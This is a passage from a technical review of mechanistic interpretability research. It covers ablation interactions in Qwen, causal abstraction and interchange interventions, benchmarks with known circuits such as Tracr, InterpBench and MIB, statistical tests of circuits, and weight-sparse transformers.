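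For Sarah/Tom in Qwen, ablating both components did 0.117 logits less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Khemais looked for a rule that predicts whether the joint damage is larger or smaller than this sum. One candidate, the sign of the sum, worked for two of the three pairs, but he concludes that three cases are too few to establish a rule. Joint effects in a pretrained model can be much larger than this. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with their outputs on sentences with unrelated names, the margin fell by 3.68 logits, less than when they replaced only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

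For two layers, Khemais also derives an exact expression for the remainder. Let H(t₁, t₂) be the score when the ablation in the earlier layer is carried out to a degree t₁ and the one in the later layer to a degree t₂, each between 0 and 1. Then

remainder = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²H/∂t₁∂t₂ dt₁ dt₂.

The mixed derivative measures how much strengthening the first ablation changes the effect of the second. To bound it, one needs to know how much a disturbance can grow on its way through the layers in between, including their attention heads. If a is a head's output and u is its normalised input at an earlier position j, then

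∂a/∂u = p W_V + p (v − a)(W_Kᵀq)ᵀ/√d,

where p is the attention weight on position j, v is the value there, q is the query, and W_V and W_K are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term is the direct effect of passing on a different value. The second arises because a different key also shifts attention towards or away from the position.

Khemais checked the resulting bound at 12 places in Qwen, with 24 small random disturbances at each, and found no violations. This is a weak test, since a random disturbance seldom points in the direction a head is most sensitive to. The bound was typically 71 times the largest response he observed. Chaining such bounds multiplies their overestimates, so two intervening layers could inflate the estimate about 5,000 times. Khemais leaves open whether a chained bound would be useful.

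### Measurements that would decide the question

Khemais's preprint dates from July 2026, and nobody appears to have published a replication or reply by early October. He describes the test as covering one model and one mechanism. Researchers have made several of the missing measurements, or similar ones, on other models.

Gong and colleagues had to show that their method for finding backup heads in GPT-2 small depended on which heads they removed, not just on how badly the removal disturbed the model. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the three name-copying heads in damage to the task, shift in the model's output and layer depth. When they removed the name-copying heads, the method ranked a backup head above another head 94 percent of the time. With the matched sets, it did so 40 percent of the time, where chance is 50. The equivalent for Qwen would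 be sets of six sites that come from the same layers as the six circuit sites and do as much damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. If those sets leave the two IOI scores far apart and the circuit sites bring them together, the collapse is specific to the circuit.

A method used by Gong and colleagues could also resolve the Anna/Mike case. After removing the name-copying heads, they held the suspected backup heads at the outputs they had produced in the intact model, and the margin fell sharply. One could do the same in Qwen with the heads outside the circuit that change most after the ablation. If the two scores then converge, those heads had been compensating. A separate run with the normalisation scales held fixed would show how much of the remaining difference comes from rescaling. Mean ablation would be a further check, because a result that appears only when outputs are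 set to zero may reflect the unusual state this creates in the model. Guo and colleagues used mean ablation to check their main finding, and the difference between replacement and deletion kept its sign.

The interaction needs a different kind of test. Measuring it for a head and an MLP in the same layer of Qwen would bring the experiment within the theorem's scope, but confirming the theorem's formula would reveal nothing about a switch, because the formula is an identity that holds for any smooth network. The empirical finding from the small networks is that the additive model tended to predict less accurately when interactions were larger. Khemais measured three interactions in Qwen but didn't compare any of them with the accuracy of the additive model's predictions.

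A similar test could show whether the collapse prediction is false. Using only the model's two scores before the ablation, the theory predicts which name the model should prefer on both sentences after it, provided the ablation comes close to meeting the conditions. With several hundred pairs, some would have a positive mean margin and others a negative one, and one could count how often the prediction is correct. The sites would have to be chosen using one group of names and tested on sentences with another.

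Even if all of these measurements clearly succeeded, the behaviour they test does not need a switch. A better task, suggested by Khemais's second small network, would list people and the cities they live in, then ask either for a person's city or for the person who lives in a given city. The instruction would select one of two operations on the same list, and a model that could no longer choose between them would make a recognisable mistake, such as repeating the city when asked who lives there. Running the prompts on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B as well, in a format it can follow, would show whether instruction tuning helped create the switch.

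## What would count as the same structure

Two networks can carry out the same procedure with different components, so whether Qwen and a marker network share a structure depends on how much must match. The table lists five possible claims, ordered by how much detail they cover.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Both networks give corresponding answers to new inputs, including corresponding mistakes | A systematic difference between their answers | How either network arrives at its answers |
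| Same algorithm | Changing an intermediate value has the effect that one algorithm predicts for both networks | In one network, no intervention produces the predicted effect | The form in which each network stores the value |
| Same geometry | The stored values form the same shape in both networks, such as a line or a circle, and moving along it has the same effect | The values form different shapes, whatever coordinates one chooses | Which heads and MLPs write and read the value |
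| Same roles and wiring | Components with matching functions feed each other in the same order, and cutting matching connections does matching damage | One network lacks a role, or works without a connection that the other needs | Where in each network the components are |
| Same addresses | Heads with the same layer and number do the same job | The job belongs to a different head | The exact weights |

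The marker networks and Qwen have different vocabularies, so even comparing their behaviour requires mapping the parts of one task to the parts of the other. For example, a marker might correspond to an instruction, and a key-value pair to a person and a city. Shared mistakes are more informative than shared successes, because any models that solve the task will give the same correct answers. But matching behaviour is weak evidence of a matching mechanism, since small networks can learn different algorithms for the same addition task.

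### Interventions on a three-number sum

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, place the algorithm between two other descriptions of a network: its inputs and outputs, which omit the mechanism, and its weights, which contain everything but explain little. The theory of causal abstraction tests an algorithm by intervening on it and on the network in parallel. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give the general condition as

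τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_ω(i)(δ(x)).

Here Nᵢ is the network under intervention i, and A_ω(i) is the algorithm under the corresponding intervention. The functions δ, ω and τ translate the network's input, the intervention and the resulting activations into the algorithm's terms. The equation must hold for every input and intervention under test. In the version researchers usually apply to networks, an alignment map gives each variable of the algorithm its own part of the network.

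The standard test is the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it takes on a different input. In the network, this is activation patching. Making the same intervention in the algorithm gives an exact prediction of what the patched network should output.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method with a network that adds three digits. The proposed algorithm first computes s = a + b and then s + c. On the input (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. If the experimenter replaces s with its value from (4, 5, 6), which is 9, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The experimenter then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activations at the place thought to hold s with those from (4, 5, 6). The network passes this test if it also outputs 12. Since 12 isn't the right answer for either input, the network can't have produced it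 by copying a finished answer.

Testing a single pair of inputs can still be misleading. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so swapping any two of them into (1, 2, 3) gives a total of 12. Taking the activations from (2, 5, 9) instead gives a different total for each pair of positions swapped.

| What the replaced activations hold | Output with activations from (4, 5, 6) | Output with activations from (2, 5, 9) |
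|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 9 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 10 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |

Even these outputs don't show whether the sum a + b is stored or a and b are stored separately, because the rest of the network could add them later. Showing that the addition has already happened requires a further test, such as trying to change a without changing b.

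If the outputs match for all pairs of inputs, and a similar test locates c, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls 100 percent accuracy exact abstraction and anything lower approximate. Interchange interventions give stronger evidence than probes, which are classifiers trained to read a value from the activations, because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses.

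Pîslar and colleagues tested the three-number sum on GPT-2 small, after fine-tuning it to add numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately, and at layer 11 only the total. Between those layers, a + b fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because the model processes a and b before c. But no partial sum fitted completely, even though the model's answers were all correct. They therefore let the algorithm vary with the input, which made the fit more accurate but left some inputs unexplained.

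The total fitted perfectly at every layer, including those where the three numbers were still separate. The search for each variable used up to 256 dimensions, which leaves room for all three numbers, and swapping all three also swaps their total. So an algorithm whose only variable is the answer fits a network that answers correctly, without explaining how the network does it. The search also needs care because the alignment map was learned from the interventions, and a flexible enough map can create a match.

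In Khemais's marker task, the variable to test is the choice of branch. In the earlier example, the list pairs a with f, c with b and d with h, the final token is c, and marker B makes f the right answer. Suppose an experimenter patches in activations from an input with marker A, the final token d and a list that pairs d with g. If these activations hold the branch, the network should read c literally and answer b. If they hold the key to look up, it should look up d and answer h. If they hold the finished answer, it should answer g. Patching from an input that differs only in its marker can't distinguish these cases, because the network should answer b in all three. The IOI pairs in Qwen have the same weakness, because patching produces the other name whether the patched sites hold the answer or something used to work it out.

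### The same variable in different coordinates

Two networks trained from different starting weights need not store a variable along the same direction. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) therefore compares properties that don't depend on the choice of directions. An algorithmic core is a small subspace of a layer's activations that is sufficient and necessary for a task and recurs in separately trained models.

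To find one, Schiffman records a layer's activations on many inputs and subtracts their average. The results form the rows of a matrix H. A second matrix, J, contains the derivatives of the task's outputs with respect to the activations. He then decomposes their product,

HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ,

and maps the first r columns of U back into activation space, where they span the core. A direction ranks highly only if the activations vary along it and the output depends on it. If P projects onto the core, replacing the activation h with Ph tests whether the core is sufficient, and replacing it with h − Ph tests whether it is necessary. Finally, Schiffman fits a linear map to the way the core's coordinates change from one step to the next. The eigenvalues of this map stay the same under any change of coordinates, so he can compare them between networks.

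He first trained three one-layer transformers on sequences of four symbols, in which each symbol's probabilities depend only on the previous symbol. Their weights had almost nothing in common. Each network's 64-dimensional stream had a three-dimensional core, and these cores were nearly at right angles to one another, with overlaps of 0.02 to 0.04. But after a linear change of coordinates, the cores' contents correlated at about 0.99, and the eigenvalues closely matched those of the process that generated the sequences.

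These results are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than they appear. On the usual measure, random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by about 3/64, or 0.05, so the right angles show only that the networks share no coordinates. The eigenvalues would match for any state that records the current symbol in three independent directions. Even the raw token vectors, which the network has not yet processed, would normally give matching eigenvalues, because the regularity is in the sequence of symbols.

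Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, is a harder test. Three two-layer networks all learned to represent adding 1 as a set of rotations, but the rotations differed, so their geometry was of the same type without being identical. With further training under weight decay, which penalises large weights, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task barely changed, but an experimenter had to remove many more before the network failed at it. The size of a core can therefore depend on how long the network trained.

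Schiffman then studied six pretrained models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. For subject-verb agreement, he found a single direction in a late layer of each model. When he reversed the activation along this direction on "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. Sentences' positions along the direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. Some correlation would be expected because all six models distinguish singular from plural, but the correlation remained positive after Schiffman controlled for whether the subject and the intervening noun were singular or plural.

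Indirect object identification needed two cores, one at the second mention of the repeated name and one at the final token. Together they took up 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model. Keeping only these cores preserved the right answer on new names and sentence types, and reversing either core reversed the answer. The reversal at the second mention is less informative, because any model that uses the repeated name could show it, than the finding that changing only the name's identity there did not reliably reverse the answer. The core therefore holds more than the name.

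When Schiffman swapped the first core, a linear map from the first core to the second predicted, on average, 77 percent of the change in the second. After he aligned the model's activations with another model's, a map taken from that other model predicted 60 percent. With a scrambled alignment, it predicted nothing. This is good evidence that models trained by different companies on different data have similar geometry, but it doesn't identify the heads that carry the information between the two positions.

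### Different circuits in one network

Researchers usually compare wiring by comparing circuits that a search has extracted. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how much these comparisons reveal by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and the model had to repeat the target. They used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. An automated search removed every connection that could be cut with little effect on the output. In each model, they ran the search three times for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits in total.

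Depending on the model, circuits from the same band shared 39 to 80 percent of their combined connections, and circuits from different bands shared 37 to 76 percent. The difference was small but statistically reliable. Someone comparing only the circuit diagrams might conclude that the model uses a separate mechanism for rare words.

The circuits' performance suggests that the model's computation does not differ across bands, even though the extracted circuits do. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization." They began with the connections found in all five conditions, added those found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other bands was 81 to 97 percent as large as on the band where the search had found the added connections.

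Their interchange test supports this less strongly. In the four larger models, activations from one band made the model output the corresponding target in another band at least 94 percent of the time. But this result is for the layer where patching worked best, which was late in the network and, in two models, the last or nearly the last. By then the activations may just hold the finished answer. The circuits weren't fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92 percent on more common words, while circuits found on more common words scored 72 percent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

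To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task much like Khemais's. One cue meant the network should copy a token from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules shared 21 percent of their connections, while circuits from repeated searches on one rule shared 79 percent. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms in a small designed network, but it might miss them in a pretrained model.

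The same wiring can thus look different after two searches. In the largest Pythia model, only 21 to 27 percent of a circuit's connections turned up in all three searches on the same band. Any comparison between two models needs a baseline for how much repeated searches of one model overlap, since a low overlap between models may come from the search. A researcher also can't transfer a circuit from a marker network to Qwen, because the two have no connections in common. The researcher has to match components by role first, then test whether cutting the matched connections has corresponding effects.

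### Heads without fixed addresses

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because the layer adds up the outputs of its heads and renumbering them changes nothing. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) therefore asks what else could carry over when someone finds a mechanism in one model and looks for it in another. He proposes five axes along which components may correspond: they may have the same function (functional), appear at the same stage of training (developmental), occupy the same absolute or relative depth (positional), interact with other components in the same way (relational), or correspond to similar regions of weight space (configurational).

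Trott illustrated the developmental and positional axes with 1-back heads, which attend to the previous token. He measured them in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. At 16 stages of training, he calculated each head's average attention from each token to the one before it in a set of English stories.

The heads appeared at similar times, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. Curves tracking the strongest 1-back attention during training correlated at 0.99 on average between models of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply. The heads' position varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the starting point, and there was little consistency in position between sizes.

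Trott did not ablate the heads, so the test shows that they share an attention pattern but not that they share a function. The developmental axis is also hard to apply to designed networks. A marker network trains on a single task, so its training steps have no natural counterpart in Qwen's pretraining.

Addresses are useful for comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version, because tuning starts from the base model's weights and leaves each head in the same position. But a head at the same address may do something different. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which a name-copying head kept its role in IOI but carried different signals depending on the wording of the sentence.

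### Whether a shared algorithm is enough

Schiffman argues that researchers should look for what separately trained models have in common, because the circuit in any one of them may be an accident of its training. On this view, two models with matching cores share the mechanism that matters, even if different heads implement it. Trott, more cautiously, thinks function is probably the only axis that has to match, but that agreement on the other axes makes it more credible that two circuits are the same.

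One objection to comparing only algorithms is that several may fit the same network. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite an exhaustive study by Méloux and colleagues, in which more than one algorithm often passed the causal tests for small networks trained on logical functions. If so, finding that one algorithm fits both a small network and a large one is only moderate evidence that they have the same structure. The experiments also have to include inputs for which plausible alternative algorithms predict different outputs, such as (2, 5, 9) for the partial sums.

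The algorithm also leaves out facts that matter for ablation. Suppose one network has the three identical carriers of the earlier example, and another has a single carrier that contributes as much as all three combined. Both networks score 3.5 on input A and −1 on input B, and both select the branch in the same way. After one carrier is ablated, the three-carrier network is still correct on both inputs, but the single-carrier network takes branch A on both. To know which component to remove, or whether a backup will compensate, one needs to know the wiring.

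Matching wiring is too strict a test for whether Qwen contains a switch, because even Khemais's own five marker networks have no common wiring. They differ in their carriers and in how they collapse. They must all share a variable that selects the branch, and an interchange intervention could test for that variable in Qwen. Finding it would not establish that Khemais's predictions about ablation also hold for Qwen, because those predictions also depend on how each network distributes computation across its components.

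## Testing circuit searches on networks whose circuit is known

A search for the branch variable in Qwen could fail because Qwen has no such variable or because the search missed it. Researchers estimate how much a method misses by running it on networks whose circuits they already know. They compile such a network from a program or train one to contain a chosen circuit.

### From a program to an attention head

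Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler from Google DeepMind that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes an MLP, and an operation that selects positions and averages a value over them becomes an attention head.

One of their programs computes, at every position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". It has three lines.

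| Line of the program | Where it ends up | Result on the input "x a c x" |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | MLP in the first layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | queries and keys of a head in the second layer | each position selects itself and all earlier ones |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | values and output matrix of the same head | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

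The compiler first builds a graph of the operations and lists every value each variable can take. It then translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, assigns these to layers, and reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. Here the stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 describe the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`.

The head's queries and keys give all selected positions the same score. The compiler multiplies the scores by 100, so the unselected positions have almost no weight after the softmax. At the third token, "c", the head gives a weight of 1/3 to each of "x", "a" and "c". Their `is_x` values are 1, 0 and 0, so the head writes 1/3. The other attention and MLP blocks do nothing, so a correct search should return exactly one MLP and one head.

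A compiled network is much tidier than a pretrained model. Most of its weights are zero, no two variables share a dimension, and it lacks the usual normalisation. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A program that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched the originals (cosine similarity was about 0.8). The compiled network had one dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. Even this limited training changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

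### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, keep the circuit fixed during training. They take a compiled network A, assign each of its components X to a component π(X) of a new transformer N, and train N from scratch. Write N(b; V←s) for the output of N on input b when component V takes its value from another input s. The training then penalises N for breaking any of three conditions:

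- N(b) is the correct answer for b.
- N(b; π(X)←s) = A(b; X←s) for every component X of the circuit.
- N(b; V←s) is still the correct answer for b if V is outside the circuit.

They added the third condition to an earlier method. Without it, a network can meet the other two conditions while components outside the circuit do part of the computation.

InterpBench contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. The other has six layers with four attention heads each and implements a simplified IOI circuit in three steps. The first finds the repeated name, the second passes this information on, and the third raises the logits of all other names. InterpBench's weights look much more natural than Tracr's. For one task, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in an MLP matrix with that in an ordinarily trained network. The divergence, which is zero for identical distributions,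 was 6.87 for Tracr and 0.16 for InterpBench.

The circuits still stand out far more than in a pretrained model. In the InterpBench IOI network, replacing a circuit component's output with its output on another input caused a wrong answer at least 48 percent of the time. For components outside the circuit, the figure was at most 0.1 percent. In GPT-2 small, the averages were 2.8 percent for components of the known IOI circuit and 0.9 percent for the rest. These averages exclude the first layer's MLP, whose role in the circuit is unclear and whose replacement caused an error almost every time.

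The circuits in InterpBench are also known only with respect to the intervention used in training. When Gupta and colleagues instead set components to zero, some components outside the circuit had large effects, and in one network zeroing such a component changed the output every time. A search that sets components to zero could therefore correctly report that components outside the official circuit affect the output. Replacing the output of every component outside the circuit with its average left the 14 classification networks with accuracies between 63 and 100 percent.

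The original training also swaps only one outside component at a time, so the penalty can miss backups. To discourage backups in 69 later networks, Gupta and colleagues swapped multiple outside components in the same run, choosing each with a probability of one half.

### How the search methods score

Most search methods rank a network's connections by importance. If the true circuit is known, one can score the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen connection outside it. This probability, the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

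Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their networks. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Subnetwork probing has two versions, one that learns which components the network can do without and one that learns which connections it can do without. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the two inputs.

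ACDC did better than subnetwork probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on circuits that researchers had traced by hand found little difference. A randomly chosen ACDC score was better than a randomly chosen EAP score 91 percent of the time. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly, but 16 networks are too few to establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods are equally good.

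EAP's poor result may be partly an artifact of the test networks. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks met the conditions perfectly. A pretrained model may not have such small gradients, so a method that fails on InterpBench could still work on a language model.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), ran a similar set of methods on an InterpBench-style IOI network and on four pretrained models. Nobody knows the true circuits of the pretrained models, so there the benchmark scores how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. If m is the difference between two logits, the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

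f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the network with every component patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone gives the same logit difference as the full model. Since larger circuits are usually more faithful, Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits with between 0.1 and 100 percent of the connections. They then compute the area between the resulting curve and 1,

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

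where C_k is the circuit that contains a proportion k of the connections. The best possible CMD is 0. The table gives results for IOI.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: CMD (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B: CMD | Gemma 2 2B: CMD | Llama-3.1-8B: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
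| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP with average outputs | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

EAP-IG does well on all the networks, but other methods' results on the known circuit don't predict their results on pretrained models well. Patching each connection separately, the most direct measurement, gives the best result on GPT-2 small but ranks the connections of the known circuit worse than chance. Information flow routes, which measure the similarity between vectors instead of intervening, score 0.71 on the known circuit but do worse than a random ranking on Gemma and Llama.

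Some of this disagreement may come from the scores rather than the networks. AUROC measures whether a method finds the right connections, while CMD measures how closely the connections it finds reproduce the behaviour, which a different set of connections might also do. Mueller and colleagues also had to use fewer examples when patching connections one by one, because that method is slow. And a single small network with one task can't represent all designed networks. Still, a good score on that network doesn't guarantee a good score on a pretrained model, and success on IOI doesn't guarantee success on harder tasks. On difficult science questions, for example, the best CMD for Llama was 0.18.

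MIB also tests methods that look for a variable instead of a circuit, such as the carry in addition. The units carry a one in "17+25=" but not in "30+47=", so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. When the swap used directions trained to pass this test, Llama gave the predicted answer 65 percent of the time at the best layer. The same method reached 84 percent for the position of the correct option in easy multiple-choice science questions, so it can work in this model. The lower figure for the carry could mean that the method missed part of it, or that Llama doesn't add by carrying.

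### Tests for a proposed circuit

High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name, but a proposed circuit contains only one of them. The circuit works by itself, but if that head is disabled, the circuit fails while the full model still works. Wang and colleagues required completeness of their IOI circuit, meaning that disabling any set of its components should affect the circuit and the full model in the same way. They also required minimality, meaning that every component must make a difference, at least when some others are disabled. The 26 heads in their circuit have about 67 million subsets, so researchers can check only a sample.

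Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced this search through subsets with three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should score higher than the full model about half the time. They allow anything between 40 and 60 percent.
- Independence: once the circuit is disabled, the rest of the model's score should carry no information about the full model's score.
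- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection they had added at random. To measure the second effect, they add random paths to the circuit and cut one new connection at a time.

The tests covered six published circuits. Among them, the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation, the induction circuit continues repeated text, and the greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

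| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | small trained transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | small trained transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Only the compiled circuits pass every test, and both circuits from a pretrained language model fail every test. But the tests are very strict. A circuit that always scored slightly below the full model would fail the equivalence test, no matter how small the difference. A pass can also be misleading, because passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the data didn't rule out the ideal. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would miss a real violation.

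The circuits that failed on minimality included unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

They also compared the circuits with random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits 90 percent as large as the whole model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a very large random circuit fails if it misses a few essential connections. Disabling any of the four trained circuits did more harm than disabling random connections outside that circuit. But when the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, disabling the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more harm.

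The type of ablation also affects the result. With patching, disabling the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than disabling all of GPT-2 small. Patching every connection gives the model's normal output on the altered sentence, while patching only some mixes activations from both sentences and can move the output further from the original answer. With zero ablation, disabling either circuit no longer did more damage than disabling the whole model. The amount of damage therefore doesn't measure how much of the mechanism a circuit contains.

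### Circuits that serve every task

A set of components can pass a comparison with random sets because the model needs those components for every task, not just the one being studied. Khemais's Qwen test had no random-set control, but adding one would not have ruled this out. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests for this directly on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, two of them instruction-tuned. Its six tasks include IOI, addition, Boolean logic and science questions.

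Each task's circuit consists of the heads and MLPs that ranked in the top 10 percent by an attribution method in at least half of the task's 1,000 examples. With EAP-IG, the circuits were consistent across examples, as a median of 89 percent of an example's top components belonged to its task's circuit. For most tasks, zeroing the circuit's components also did more damage than zeroing random components of the same number and type. Boolean logic was the main exception.

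Li and Subramani measured specificity as the accuracy a task lost when they zeroed its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it lost when they zeroed the other five tasks' circuits. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 points with a second attribution method, RelP. Seeing addition fail after zeroing the addition circuit would therefore reveal little about addition, because zeroing an unrelated task's circuit would have had about the same effect.

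The circuits overlap mainly in their MLPs, and some of this overlap is unavoidable. In the Gemma models, more than 93 percent of the components in EAP-IG circuits are MLPs. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which only 26 are MLPs. A 23-component circuit with this composition contains at least 21 MLPs, so any two such circuits share at least 16. A random control should also contain 21 MLPs, but at most five remain outside the circuit. The small difference in damage could also be partly a floor effect, if zeroing any of these circuits reduces the model to guessing.

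The choice of attribution method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks shared 56 percent of their combined components on average, while circuits found with EAP-IG and RelP for the same task shared only 23 percent. A researcher comparing a small network's circuit with a pretrained model's therefore has to use the same method on both.

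Searching among individual MLP neurons gave the opposite result. Zeroing a task's own neurons damaged performance on that task far more than zeroing another task's neurons did, but in the median example only about 4 percent of the selected neurons belonged to the task's circuit. Whole heads and MLPs therefore seem too coarse to isolate a task, and the selection of single neurons seems to vary too much between examples to describe it.

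### Sparse language models and bridges

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained language models whose circuits would be easier to find, rather than training a network to contain a known circuit. The models learn from scratch to predict the next token, but after each update the training procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, so each component can read from and write to only a few others. The circuits still emerge from training, but the constraint favours simple ones.

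On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the sparsity constraint) that predicted text about equally well. Ablating the few nodes in a circuit severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

This doesn't by itself explain any existing model. To explain one, the OpenAI researchers start with a trained dense model and train a sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that convert the activations of one model into those of the other at several depths. A computation can begin in the dense model, cross a bridge and continue in the sparse one, or the reverse. The researchers train the sparse model and the bridges so that all such mixed paths predict text well.

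A researcher can change an activation whose role is clear in the sparse model, then use a bridge to convert the change and apply it to the dense model. If the dense model's output changes as expected from the sparse circuit, the dense model's activations contain a direction with the corresponding effect. The evidence from such interventions is preliminary.

Even a clear success would not show how the dense model is wired. The bridges are trained to make the two models compatible, so a match between the models is weaker evidence than a match between separately trained models. The difference in circuit size also suggests that the dense model may use many components to do what the sparse model does with a few.

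A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. It compared a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary pretrained model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models each had a valid explanation, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. An explanation of one weight in a sparse model may therefore have no counterpart among the weights of the dense model that a bridge connects it to.

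## Fitting a written algorithm to a pretrained model

Bridges connect two trained networks, but researchers can also replace the small network with a written algorithm that describes the mechanism. They then learn a map from the algorithm's variables to the pretrained model's activations. Because they fit the map to make the algorithm succeed, they have to show that the mechanism is in the model and not just in the map.

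### Distributed alignment search

A variable can be spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the problem with a network of two hidden neurons. It receives two truth values, x₁ and x₂ (1 for true, 0 for false), and should output "true" only if both are true. The neurons compute

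h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and the network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8.

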